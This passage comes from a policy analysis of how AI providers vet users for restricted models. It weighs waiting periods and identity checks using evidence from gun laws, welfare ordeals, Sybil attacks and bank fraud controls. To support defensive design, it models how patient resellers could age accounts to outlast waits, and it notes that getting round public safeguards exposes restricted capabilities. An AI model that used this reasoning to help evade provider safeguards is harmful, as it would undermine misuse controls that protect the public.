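People who work outside the restricted fields lose little by using the public version. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. But because the underlying abilities are the same, anyone who can get around the public version's safeguards can use the restricted capabilities without passing the vetting.

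### Access for biologists

Approval for security work has no effect on Anthropic's biology safeguards. A company that tests networks and also develops drugs needs separate approval for each, much as it would under Wybitul's scheme.

Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said in August 2026 that Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development queries, so researchers in those fields had to use its Opus models. A month later, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the first participants had joined the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos. By November, researchers could apply to the program themselves.

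Better filters can reduce the number of people who need vetting, because users whose harmless questions are no longer refused have no reason to submit identification. Anthropic found that its newer biology safeguards interrupted harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than the ones it had launched with Fable 5. It still asks for credentials for professional research, which is harder to distinguish from misuse by its content.

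OpenAI has several routes for biologists. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for organisations that want to use its main models for biological work. The applicant must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to act for the organisation. The proposed research must also fit the institution's mission, which would make it harder for organisations whose work is unrelated to biology to qualify.

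An approved organisation must appoint someone to watch for misuse by its own staff and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access. If a breach of the terms leads to claims from third parties, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs. These duties address a weakness of vetting institutions, which is that a respectable university can employ a dangerous person. They also give the institution a financial reason to be careful about whom it gives access to.

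The more specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has its own approval process. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that the first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI reserved access for organisations that did legitimate research, worked to improve human health and had strong security controls.

Smaller groups may have a better chance with OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers free use of the model to researchers and public health teams working on defences such as disease surveillance and vaccines. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services, but is open only to those that already have a service agreement with the company.

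OpenAI accepts individuals for the lower level of its security programme, but its biology form is for organisations only. The difference probably reflects how the two fields work. Many capable security researchers are freelancers or volunteers who maintain open-source software, so admitting only organisations would exclude people who do much of the defensive work. Most serious biology is done by employees of laboratories that already have a safety committee and restrict who can enter.

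In April 2025 Google announced Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, and offered it to selected organisations and professionals for research. Google also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. According to Anthropic, customers who want the looser safeguards there must still get Anthropic's approval and turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

### What governments ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. It mentions limiting an API to vetted users and widening access gradually as the provider learns from monitoring.

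Companies that sign the code agree that their safety measures should withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. For a vetting scheme, that would reasonably include testing whether an impostor can get through, though the code leaves the method to the company. It does not require a passport check, a minimum age for a business or a specific waiting period.

The United States government has become much more directly involved. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with government approval. An October analysis in *Lawfare* noted that the executive order behind the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement, but argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

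The US government also influences which customers get access. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in September, only American organisations could use it, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. A foreign hospital or bank could therefore pass every check on its identity and purpose and still have to wait for a political decision.

Anthropic reviews every request for Specialized Access, its highest security level, "in collaboration with the US government", and gives this as its reason for setting no target date. There is an obvious case for involving the government, since officials may know things about an applicant that a private company cannot find out, and the systems at stake include power grids and interbank transfers. But the guide for applicants does not name the agency involved or explain whether it can veto a request,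 so a rejected organisation may not know whom it needs to persuade.

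## How could making an attacker wait reduce misuse?

A fixed waiting period applies to everyone and, unlike a review of each application for a restricted model, gives the provider no information about the applicant. It therefore has to separate misusers from ordinary customers in some other way. Some people may lose interest before the wait ends, and others may decide that access isn't worth the trouble. Economists have studied both effects, in gun buyers and welfare applicants, and their results suggest that a wait alone does little against someone who plans ahead.

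### Outlasting an impulse

The best evidence that a short delay can prevent serious harm comes from American gun law. Some states make people wait, typically for two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) examined every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. It compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change in other states over the same years, which removes the effects of national trends and of fixed differences between states. It also adjusted for factors including poverty, alcohol consumption, age and background checks.

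Waiting periods were associated with a 17% fall in gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state. But a state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may also be taking other steps to reduce violence. Luca and his co-authors therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from February 1994 until an instant background check replaced it in November 1998. The estimate was again 17%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, which suggests that people who couldn't get a gun at once did not simply kill in some other way.

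Waiting periods for gun purchases may reduce violence because anger passes. Research has found 10% more domestic violence after the local football team unexpectedly lost. A delay might also outlast a brief opportunity to use the gun, or deter a buyer whose reason for wanting one is temporary.

Other researchers have found smaller effects on homicide, or none. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2% to 5% but had no statistically significant link with homicide. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2018) studied a six-month surge in demand for guns that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states with delays, and homicide rates there were 3% lower than in states where buyers could take a handgun home immediately. Careful planners are unlikely to abandon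 a purchase over a few days' wait, so the sales figures are good evidence that some buyers were acting on impulse.

RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce homicides and gun suicides. A later analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimated gun homicides with a waiting period at 0.99 times the level without one, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14. The 17% reduction corresponds to 0.83, just outside that interval, so the true effect on homicide may be much smaller than 17%.

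Even if waiting periods do reduce gun homicides by 17%, about five in six still happen. The ones a wait prevents are presumably the least planned, but the misuse that most worries AI companies is usually planned. Three quarters of the terrorism cases that Zhang cites involved more than 20 days of planning, whereas handgun waits typically last a week or less. Fraud gangs are motivated by money, and a month's wait would not remove that motive.

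A waiting period delays someone acting in sudden anger, but a gang that expects to need accounts in March can avoid the delay by opening them in January. Unless the attacker already has an older account, a wait can still disrupt a planned operation that depends on something short-lived, such as a stolen card or a newly published software flaw that most companies haven't fixed.

AI users can also go elsewhere more easily than gun buyers. *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), from the social science data archive ICPSR, summarizes a study by Arnold and Priestley of American counties from 1991 to 2019. Waiting periods cut gun suicides by about 5%, with the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Someone who faces a wait at one AI company can sign up with another in minutes, or download a model and run it privately.

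Waiting periods for gun purchases delay access to the gun itself, but customers waiting for higher API limits can usually use the model from the first day. An angry person who wants a few abusive messages or one dangerous answer may never reach the initial limit. The argument that waiting gives people time to cool off is therefore stronger when the wait withholds the model or feature itself.

### Screening people by inconvenience

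A wait could also deter some attackers by being annoying. Governments face a similar problem when they give money to the poor, because people who are not poor may apply as well. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) argued that it can help to make applicants go through an "ordeal", a burden whose only benefit is that it sorts the applicants. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another only 10. If applying reduces each person's well-being by 11 units, only the first will apply. Eyal and Herlitz count long waiting times, travel and form-filling among the ordeals that people face in healthcare.

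Keeping impostors out can also help the people who remain. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, a government wants to help a low earner without tempting a high earner to work less and claim the money too. With no cap on recipients' earnings, the low earner would choose to earn 4.375 units, and the government could pay 1.25 units before tempting the high earner. Capping earnings at 3.6 units lets it pay 1.575, which leaves the low earner better off despite the restriction. An AI provider could make a similar case for a wait, if the wait kept out so many attackers that the provider could safely give higher limits to everyone who completed it.

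All this depends on the ordeal costing impostors substantially more than genuine applicants, or on impostors having less to gain. Neither is obviously true of API access. In an invented example, a hobbyist values access at $20, while a start-up and a fraud gang each value it at $10,000. A 30-day wait costs the hobbyist $25 in lost enthusiasm, the start-up $3,000 in delayed sales, and the gang only $50, because it opened its accounts last month. Only the hobbyist gives up, and the wait costs the start-up sixty times as much as the gang.

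Field evidence shows that ordeals can screen people well or badly. In *Self-Targeting* (2013), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested one across 400 Indonesian villages, with a cash programme that paid poor families about $130 a year for six years. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, officials followed their normal procedure. They visited households they thought might be poor and enrolled those that passed a test based on about 30 easily observed facts, such as roof type and motorbike ownership. In the other half, families had to travel to a registration site, queue and apply before facing the same test.

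Requiring households to apply improved the targeting. Recipients in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than recipients elsewhere, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to get the money. Only about 60% of the poorest households applied, so some still missed out, but the officials' normal procedure had missed even more.

The inconvenience seems to have mattered less than the test that followed it. When the researchers moved the registration site farther away, fewer people applied, but rich and poor dropped out at roughly equal rates. Requiring both spouses to attend did not improve selection either. Their model suggests that richer families did not apply mainly because they expected to fail the test.

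Applying cost an average household about $1.70 in time and money and could bring in $780 over six years. On those averages, applying was worthwhile for any household with a better than 1 in 450 chance of success. The costs were higher for richer families, who may not have weighed the odds so carefully. Still, a small hurdle probably deters people with much to gain only when they are almost certain to fail the check that follows.

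An ordeal had the opposite effect when the US government closed 118 local Social Security offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared the surrounding areas with areas whose offices closed several years later. Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%, so the share of applications that succeeded fell by about 7% (0.84 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.93). The added trouble had disproportionately discouraged people who would have qualified.

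People with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions were the most likely to drop out. Congestion at neighbouring offices explained 54% of the fall in applications, and longer drives explained 4%. By the government's standard of who deserved support, the closures cost society about five times as much as they saved. If only the most severely disabled counted as deserving, the closures did more good than harm.

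Nichols and Zeckhauser assumed that the people a programme wants to exclude are busy and well paid, so wasting their time hurts them most. Deshpande and Li point out that a mentally demanding ordeal can have the opposite effect, because those people find it easier than the intended recipients do. For example, complicated forms are harder for someone who is ill and has little education than for a healthy graduate.

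Added complexity in onboarding probably hurts a determined misuser less than it hurts a new developer, just as the office closures hurt capable applicants less. A new developer has to learn the process to open a single account. A misuser who registers repeatedly finds the hundredth registration easier than the first, and a group that opens accounts for a living can write software to do the work.

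The Indonesian result would apply if misusers expected to fail a check at the end of the wait. A plain waiting period has no such check, so misusers can expect to get access if they wait, just as rich families would expect to be paid in a village that paid everyone who turned up.

### When a new identity costs nothing

Ordeals rely on each person applying only once, but an attacker can apply as many times as the provider will accept new accounts. Douceur named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a study of networks of computers that share work without a central operator. These networks often give the same job to several computers in case one is faulty or hostile, but this doesn't help if one person secretly controls all of them.

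Douceur showed that, without a trusted authority, the only direct way to establish that two strangers are different people is to set them a task that one person couldn't do alone. For example, each might have to solve a difficult mathematical puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 50 members. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of members by solving one puzzle, then using the same machine to solve the next under another name.

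A waiting period limits the number of accounts an attacker can open even less than a puzzle does, because a thousand accounts can wait through the same month, while one machine needs extra time to solve each additional puzzle.

Some resources are harder to reuse across identities. Douceur notes that a storage test can continue indefinitely. The tester gives each identity a large block of data and keeps asking for random parts of it, so disk space used for one identity can't be used for another. For API accounts, a deposit that the provider held for as long as the account existed would have a similar effect. Deposits of $100 on 700 accounts would tie up $70,000. Ordinary prepaid credit is a weaker obstacle, because the attacker can spend it on the misuse.

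An API provider can rely on an outside authority, such as a passport office, to check identities, which Douceur's network can't do. OpenAI does this when it lets each person verify only one account or organisation. Without identity checks, any new customer could be one the provider banned yesterday.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines the harm done when people can easily return under new names. It describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After members exposed her, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, then to others, so bans had little effect on her. When people can change names this easily, members have reason to distrust every newcomer, who may be someone they have already thrown out. In a group for parents of premature babies, the suspicion left by a different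 impostor put off some newcomers.

In their model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Everyone can see the past behaviour attached to each name. Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent, because other players can punish a cheat in the next round. But if players can change names freely, one can cheat, drop the name and return as an apparent newcomer.

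Established players can deter others from cheating and then starting again as newcomers by treating all newcomers badly for a while. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Cheating gains a player one extra unit, so a player who starts again must lose at least one unit on average. If a tenth of the players leave after each round and newcomers replace them, their formula implies that established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. This wastes about 5% of the gains possible from full cooperation, and much of the burden falls on genuine newcomers.

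Punishing newcomers only when someone has recently cheated would rarely spare them in a large group, because somebody nearly always has, on purpose or by accident, for example when a lost connection looks like bad sportsmanship. Friedman and Resnick proved that once such mistakes are possible, no stable arrangement does much better than treating all newcomers badly at first, so this treatment is unavoidable if people can replace their names freely.

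Low limits for new accounts are a form of dues. They make it less attractive to break the rules and start again, but they also burden honest newcomers somewhat. In the model, the most efficient dues pass from newcomers to established members, who gain part of what newcomers lose. Friedman and Resnick call a time-consuming registration process "clearly wasteful" because nobody receives the time that newcomers lose.

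An entry fee avoids that waste but works badly when some people are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a poor player feels the loss of a unit of money a hundred times as strongly as a wealthy one. A tenth of players leave each round, so a player stays for ten rounds on average and can gain about 10 in total. The fee would have to exceed 100 to deter a wealthy player from cheating for one extra unit, and no poor player would pay that. A compromise fee may exclude some poor players and still fail to stop the richest from cheating.

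They also mention a bond that a central authority confiscates from rule-breakers. They worry that people on the internet would distrust such an authority, but an API provider already acts as one. An honest customer could get the bond back, so it would cost them much less than a fee of the same size, although they would still need the money up front.

Friedman and Resnick favour having a trusted intermediary give each person a single "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a particular community. Members could trust a newcomer who used one, since that person couldn't cheat and come back with another. The identifier need not reveal who the person is. Friedman and Resnick compare the cryptography to a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks the applicant's real signature on the outside, then signs the envelope. The carbon copies that signature onto the letter inside, so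 the applicant has a certified identifier that the intermediary has never seen.

If several AI companies accepted the same identifier, a ban at one could apply at all of them without any of them knowing the customer's name. Dues for newcomers would then be unnecessary in the model. But this assumes that each person can obtain only one identifier and won't sell it. An attacker who can pay strangers to register can still get new identities, though they cost more than invented ones.

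Dues also work only on people who value a good reputation more than what they could gain by cheating once. Friedman and Resnick include a few malicious players who enjoy making others suffer, and treat them as a hazard the community has to live with. Someone who wants one dangerous answer has little use for a good reputation afterwards. A reseller is easier to influence, because it has to keep replacing its accounts and each new one adds to its costs.

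### What a 30-day wait costs a patient attacker

In an example with invented figures, such a reseller needs 100 working accounts at any time, and the provider bans each one after five days of use. The reseller must therefore open 100 ÷ 5 = 20 accounts a day to replace the banned ones.

Now the provider adds a 30-day wait before an account becomes useful. The reseller keeps opening 20 accounts a day but has nothing to sell for the first month. By the end of that month, it has 600 accounts still waiting. From then on, 20 accounts finish the wait each day, exactly enough to replace those the provider bans. The reseller is back to 100 working accounts without opening any more per day than before.

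The wait has cost the reseller one month's business, and it has had to maintain 600 idle accounts. If each account has to hold $5 of credit, that ties up $3,000, which the reseller can spend once the accounts mature. If demand suddenly doubles, the reseller needs spare aged accounts or another month to age new ones. But if demand stays steady, it can produce as much as before for as long as it likes.

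The result changes if the provider catches some accounts while they are idle. If it catches 2% of the remaining idle accounts each day, about 55% (0.98³⁰) are left after 30 days. To get 20 mature accounts a day, the reseller must then open about 37 a day (20 ÷ 0.545).

The same calculation works for other cases. If the attacker needs *A* active accounts that each last *L* days, and the provider catches a share *d* of idle accounts each day during a wait of *W* days, then:

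accounts opened per day = *A* ÷ (*L* × (1 − *d*)^*W*)

| Wait | Idle accounts caught each day | Accounts opened each day | Ageing stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 0 |
| 30 days | 0% | 20 | 600 |
| 3 days | 2% | about 21 | about 60 |
| 7 days | 2% | about 23 | about 150 |
| 30 days | 2% | about 37 | about 830 |
| 30 days | 5% | about 93 | about 1,460 |

When *d* is zero, the length of the wait doesn't affect how many accounts the attacker must open each day. A wait therefore raises the attacker's ongoing costs mainly by giving the provider time to find bad accounts, or by making the attacker hold more of something expensive.

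The price of an identity determines how much the extra accounts matter. If each account costs $2, going from 20 to 37 a day raises the reseller's daily bill from $40 to $74, which may matter little to a profitable business. If each needs a different person's passport and costs $50, the bill rises from $1,000 to $1,850. Raising the price from $2 to $50 without any wait would add $960 a day, far more than the $34 added by the 30-day wait when accounts cost $2. The real figures depend on what criminal markets charge.

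The provider needs something to investigate while an account is idle, such as a disputed payment or sign-up details that match a banned customer's. Waiting periods for gun purchases have a similar purpose. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* explains that they give police time to find out whether a buyer is acting for someone who is legally barred from owning a gun. This can help prevent planned crimes as well as impulsive ones, because it doesn't depend on anyone's anger fading.

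Assuming a constant detection rate of 2% a day probably overstates the benefit of long waits, because many warning signs may appear in the first few days. If the provider catches 30% of bad accounts in the first week and none after that, the reseller must open about 29 accounts a day whether the wait lasts seven days or 30. The last 23 days of a 30-day wait would then delay honest customers without catching any more bad accounts.

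The accounts that survive the wait may also be better disguised than those the provider catches. If they last six days in use instead of five, the reseller needs to open about 31 accounts a day at the 2% detection rate, rather than 37. To measure how much a waiting period helps, a provider would have to count the accounts it catches during the wait that it would not have caught as quickly once they were active.

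The provider could also try to catch active accounts sooner. If it banned each account after two and a half days of use instead of five, the reseller would have to open 40 accounts a day. That is slightly more than with the 30-day wait and 2% detection, and honest customers wouldn't have to wait.

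## What do banks and payment firms know about waiting periods and identity checks?

A stolen card often looks valid until its owner disputes a charge, so a bank that waits a few days can discover a theft it could not have detected on the first day. AI providers also take card payments, and payment fraud is the closest source of evidence on how a waiting period might help them. Banks' experience suggests that a delay works when someone outside the criminal's control is likely to report the fraud before the delay ends. A delay does little when the criminal owns the account and nobody else knows anything is wrong.

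### What time reveals about a stolen card

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank that issued the card can take the money back from the seller (a chargeback). Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days for disputes over fraud, so an AI company can't be sure a card payment will stand until about four months have passed. Many cardholders complain much sooner, because they get a phone alert from their bank or check their account.

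An example with invented figures shows how those complaints reduce losses when a provider delays a higher spending limit. A thief opens an API account with a stolen card. The provider lets the account spend $100 at first and another $5,000 after three days, and the thief spends each allowance as soon as it is available. Each day, owners report 15% of the stolen cards that still work, and the provider closes the accounts those cards paid for. After three days, 61% of the cards (0.85³) still work, so the provider expects to lose $100 plus 61% of $5,000, or about $3,170 per card.

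| Wait before the further $5,000 | Stolen cards still working | Expected loss per card |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $5,100 |
| 3 days | 61% | about $3,170 |
| 7 days | 32% | about $1,700 |
| 30 days | under 1% | about $140 |

The first three days of waiting save about $640 a day, and the last 23 days of a 30-day wait save about $70 a day. If most owners noticed the theft only when a monthly statement arrived, a seven-day wait would catch very little of it and a 30-day wait might catch most of it. A provider can work out a sensible length for the wait from its own records of how long disputes take to arrive.

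The low starting limit also has to apply to the card itself, or a thief could attach one card to 50 new accounts and spend $5,000 on the first day.

Prepayment solves only part of the problem, because a thief can use the credit before the card's owner complains. When the owner disputes a $100 payment weeks later, the provider loses the $100 and usually pays a dispute fee.

Some sellers get the information earlier by asking the cardholder to approve the payment through their bank, often in its app. This procedure, 3-D Secure, usually moves the cost of fraud from the seller to the card's issuer. A thief who has only the card number normally can't approve the payment, so the seller has less reason to wait.

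None of this affects a misuser who pays with their own money. Nobody disputes the payment, and a provider that waited four months for a chargeback would learn nothing about what the customer plans to do with the model.

### Holds on deposits in new American accounts

Paper cheques create a similar problem for banks. A cheque can look good when a customer deposits it, but the paying bank may return it days later because the account is empty or the signature is forged. If the customer has already withdrawn the money, the bank that accepted the cheque may never get it back.

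Regulation CC, which implements the Expedited Funds Availability Act, lets American banks hold some deposits for longer when an account is new. According to the FDIC's *VI-1 Expedited Funds Availability Act* (2024), Congress passed the act in August 1987 and it took effect in September 1988. Its main purpose was to make banks release deposits faster, so the longer holds for new accounts are an exception to its limits on holds.

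Under US federal regulations, as published on eCFR, a bank account is new for its first 30 calendar days. During that period, the bank must still release cash and electronic payments on the next business day. For relatively safe cheques, such as those from the government, it must release the first $6,725 deposited in a day on the next business day, but may hold the rest until the ninth. The usual deadlines for ordinary cheques don't apply to new accounts.

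The length of the hold depends on what the bank could still find out. By waiting, a bank can learn that a cheque is worthless, but it learns almost nothing more about cash. An AI provider that followed the same logic would delay a higher limit after a card payment, but not after a bank transfer that had already cleared. The American rule also makes an exception for established customers who open another account at the same bank, so their history with the bank matters more than the age of the new account.

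The act has included the exception for new accounts from the start, so there is no simple before-and-after comparison to show how much fraud it prevents. Asian banks introduced their delays more recently, and officials there have published figures.

### Giving a victim time to notice

In December 2021 scammers sent customers of OCBC, a Singaporean bank, text messages that appeared to come from the bank and led to copies of its website. Customers typed their passwords and one-time codes into these sites, which let the scammers take over their accounts. The finance minister, speaking for the central bank, MAS, told Parliament that 790 customers had lost S$13.7 million, most of it in eight days.

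On 19 January 2022, Singapore's central bank and banking association gave banks two weeks to tighten their security (MAS and ABS, 2022). Banks had to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital token, the feature of a banking app that approves payments. This meant a scammer with a stolen password could no longer set up a token on another phone and use it immediately.

The wait helps only if the victim learns of the intrusion and can reach the bank in time. During the OCBC scam, calls overwhelmed the bank's call centre. MAS and ABS therefore also required banks to set up dedicated teams for fraud reports, to alert customers to smaller payments, and to send an alert to a customer's existing phone number or email when someone asked to change it. They banned clickable links in banks' messages to retail customers as well.

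So many changes came in the same fortnight that nobody can tell how much the 12-hour wait achieved, even from the official figures. *Safeguarding Bank Customers* (Lim, 2024) reproduces a parliamentary exchange in which a minister said that phishing cases had fallen by 16% and losses by 14% between 2022 and 2023. But banks already had the wait in place for almost all of 2022, so this compares two years that both had it. Police counts of phishing cases rose from 5,023 in 2021 to 7,097 in 2022, when the wait began. Many of those cases involved stolen card details rather than a new token, so the rise isn't good evidence that the wait failed.

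MAS and ABS's *Additional Measures to Strengthen the Security of Digital Banking* (2022) gave banks until the end of October to add more confirmations for risky transactions and to set a default limit on online transfers.

Malaysia adopted a similar package. In September 2022 its central bank governor, Nor Shamsiah, announced a cooling-off period for customers who enrol in online banking or register a device for the first time, during which they can't bank online at all (*Launch of the Financial Crime Exhibition*, 2022). The period lasts 12 hours, according to the consumer finance site RinggitPlus (*How banks protect you from online scams*).

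In a speech that BIS, an international organisation of central banks, published in October 2023, the next governor reported a 58% fall over five months in unauthorised online banking transactions. The Star's *BNM* (2025), a Malaysian newspaper report, adds that tighter security controls helped banks stop more than RM399 million in attempted fraudulent transactions in 2024. Neither figure isolates the effect of the cooling-off period, because it was one of five measures and banks were also replacing text-message codes and limiting each customer to one approved device. The 58% figure is based on reports to a national scam centre that opened in October 2022, after the previous governor had announced the measures, so the centre has no figures from before the announcement.

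Scammers can also avoid a wait on new devices by persuading victims to send the money from their own phones. About 95% of online fraud cases in Malaysia involve payments that victims authorised themselves, according to The Star's *Central bank eyes stronger safeguards for bank fraud victims* (2026). In Singapore the share was 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025, according to Deputy Prime Minister Gan's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026).

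Singapore's banks began to hold more payments that customers had approved. The rule, described in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), covers accounts with at least S$50,000. If a digital transfer would bring the past day's withdrawals to more than half the balance, the bank holds it for 24 hours or rejects it. The association calls the hold a "cognitive break", during which a victim can realise what has happened and cancel.

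A patient scammer could try to stay just under the threshold by having a victim with S$200,000 send S$100,000 on the first day, S$50,000 on the second and S$25,000 on the third. The remaining S$25,000 would then fall outside the rule. Banks also use other warning signs and might stop the transfers anyway, but a published threshold makes the scam easier to plan. The finance minister had said in his 2022 statement that it would be "counter-productive to publish the specific calibration of these controls".

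Losses fell after the hold began. Chua (2026), in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, reports that Singapore's scam losses fell by 18%, from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million a year later. The number of cases fell by 14%, so the average loss per case fell by only about 4%, from roughly S$25,500 to S$24,400. If the hold had stopped many large withdrawals, one might expect a bigger drop in the average, though a change in the mix of scams could hide that effect.

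Scam cases had fallen by 26% in the first half of 2025, before the new rule. The police attributed the 2026 improvement to other work, such as ordering Apple, Google and Meta to adopt anti-scam measures. The police had also disrupted tens of thousands of phone lines and WhatsApp accounts.

### Britain's power to delay suspicious payments

Britain took a more selective approach. Banks previously had to complete most payments by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion*. Since 30 October 2024, they can take up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or someone else. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* notes that the bank must explain the delay to the customer and complete or refuse the payment by the end of the fourth business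 day after receiving the order.

Most customers never experience this delay, because a bank needs a reason to suspect a particular payment. During the delay, the bank can ask questions, call the police or check with the receiving bank. A fixed waiting period for every new API account includes no such investigation unless the provider adds one.

Seers reported for Reuters that British losses to authorised payment scams grew by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. That was the first full year in which firms had the power to delay payments, and losses might have grown even more without the delays. When an MP asked how often firms had used the power in 2025 and how much fraud it had interrupted, the Treasury minister Blake (2026) replied in *Payments* that payment firms decide case by case whether to use it.

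Another large change makes the loss figures harder to interpret. On 7 October 2024, three weeks before the power began, Britain started requiring payment firms to reimburse most scam victims. Victims got back 88% of the money lost over the following 18 months, according to the country's payments regulator, PSR (2026), compared with an industry figure of 61% for 2024. The requirement gives firms a stronger reason to stop suspicious payments, but it may also make customers more willing to report their losses.

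*Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, used monthly data and information from 23 payment firms to study British scam policies. It describes attributing effects to the policies as the main difficulty throughout. The summary report, *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), lists the reimbursement rules and the publication of firms' scam data as the policies under study, but not the power to delay payments. Britain therefore has no comparable evaluation of payment delays.

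### When the criminal owns the account

The delays in Singapore, Malaysia and Britain give a victim or a suspicious bank time to intervene. A delay could also help an API customer whose key has been stolen. Since 17 November 2024, HSBC Malaysia customers who raise their online transaction limit have had to wait 12 hours for the increase, according to the bank's *Security hub*. An AI provider could do the same for established accounts and alert the owner as soon as someone asked for a higher limit. A thief would be held to the old limit for those 12 hours, and the delay would matter little to an owner who planned ahead.

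But someone who opens their own account to write malware or distill a model has no reason to report themselves. An alert would go to the misuser, who could ignore it and wait. Most planned misuse of AI is more like this than a scam on a bank customer, unless the misuser has stolen the account or card.

Lenders have long dealt with criminals who build up their own accounts. To create a synthetic identity, a fraudster combines real and invented details, often a child's Social Security number with a made-up name and date of birth. The first application for credit usually fails, but it can lead a credit bureau to open a file on the invented person. The fraudster then gets a card with a small limit and pays the bills on time for months or years. Once the limit is high enough, the fraudster borrows as much as possible and disappears, a scheme lenders call a bust-out.

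In 2013, American prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people over a scheme involving more than 7,000 false identities and 25,000 credit cards. The group raised the false identities' credit scores, borrowed heavily and left lenders with losses of at least $200 million.

In synthetic identity fraud, someone borrows under a combination of name and Social Security number that belongs to no real person. A 2019 Federal Reserve paper cites a consultancy's estimate that this fraud cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016, up to a fifth of their credit losses. The average loss was about $15,000 per account. The total is uncertain because lenders often can't tell a vanished fraudster from an ordinary customer who has stopped paying, and with no real person behind the identity, nobody is likely to complain about the debt.

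Time alone is a poor defence, because a fraudster who keeps paying makes the account look better the longer it stays open. Ageing an account this way takes more work than leaving an API account idle, and criminals still find it worthwhile. A provider could make ageing harder by replacing a fixed wait with a requirement for steady, normal-looking use, but lenders already ask for something similar and still lose money.

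However, a borrower who gets a higher limit can borrow the lender's money and not repay it, while a prepaid API customer only gains the right to buy more. A reseller or a company that wants to distill a model might still find that right worth months of preparation.

American lenders can now use an identity check meant to catch synthetic identities, which belong to invented people. Under a 2018 law, the Social Security Administration opened an electronic service that confirms, with the applicant's consent, whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number belong together. A mismatch can expose a synthetic identity on the first day, whereas a waiting period would not have exposed it at all. The service can't help when a criminal uses a real person's complete details.

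### Do firms carry out the identity checks?

An identity check can also fail because the firm never asks for the documents. In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this by posing as customers who wanted to set up companies without revealing their names. A shell company exists only on paper, and if no one knows who owns it, it can be used to hide bribes or the proceeds of crime. International standards therefore require firms that create companies for clients to identify the people behind them.

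The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. They used 21 different aliases, some designed to suggest corruption or terrorism, and compared the replies to see whether firms were stricter with riskier customers. Nearly half the firms failed to ask for the identification the law required, according to BYU News' *Money laundering made easy*. In about 22% of the replies, firms asked for no identity documents.

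Despite the reputation of tax havens, firms there were more likely to ask for proper identification than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the international rules did not make them more likely to comply, and compliance fell when they were offered extra money for secrecy.

When about half of firms skip the proper check, the system as a whole is much weaker than that rate suggests, because a criminal needs to find only one such firm. If each firm that replies has an independent 48% chance of skipping the check, someone who hears back from five has about a 96% chance of finding at least one that skips it (1 − 0.52⁵). The researchers did not complete the purchases, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Others never replied, and some of those may have been refusing a suspicious customer.

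The team later did the same with banks. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the investigative journalism network ICIJ, describes how the team approached thousands of banks and other intermediaries on behalf of low- and high-risk companies. It concludes that financial firms "continue to turn a blind eye" to customers who might be involved in crime.

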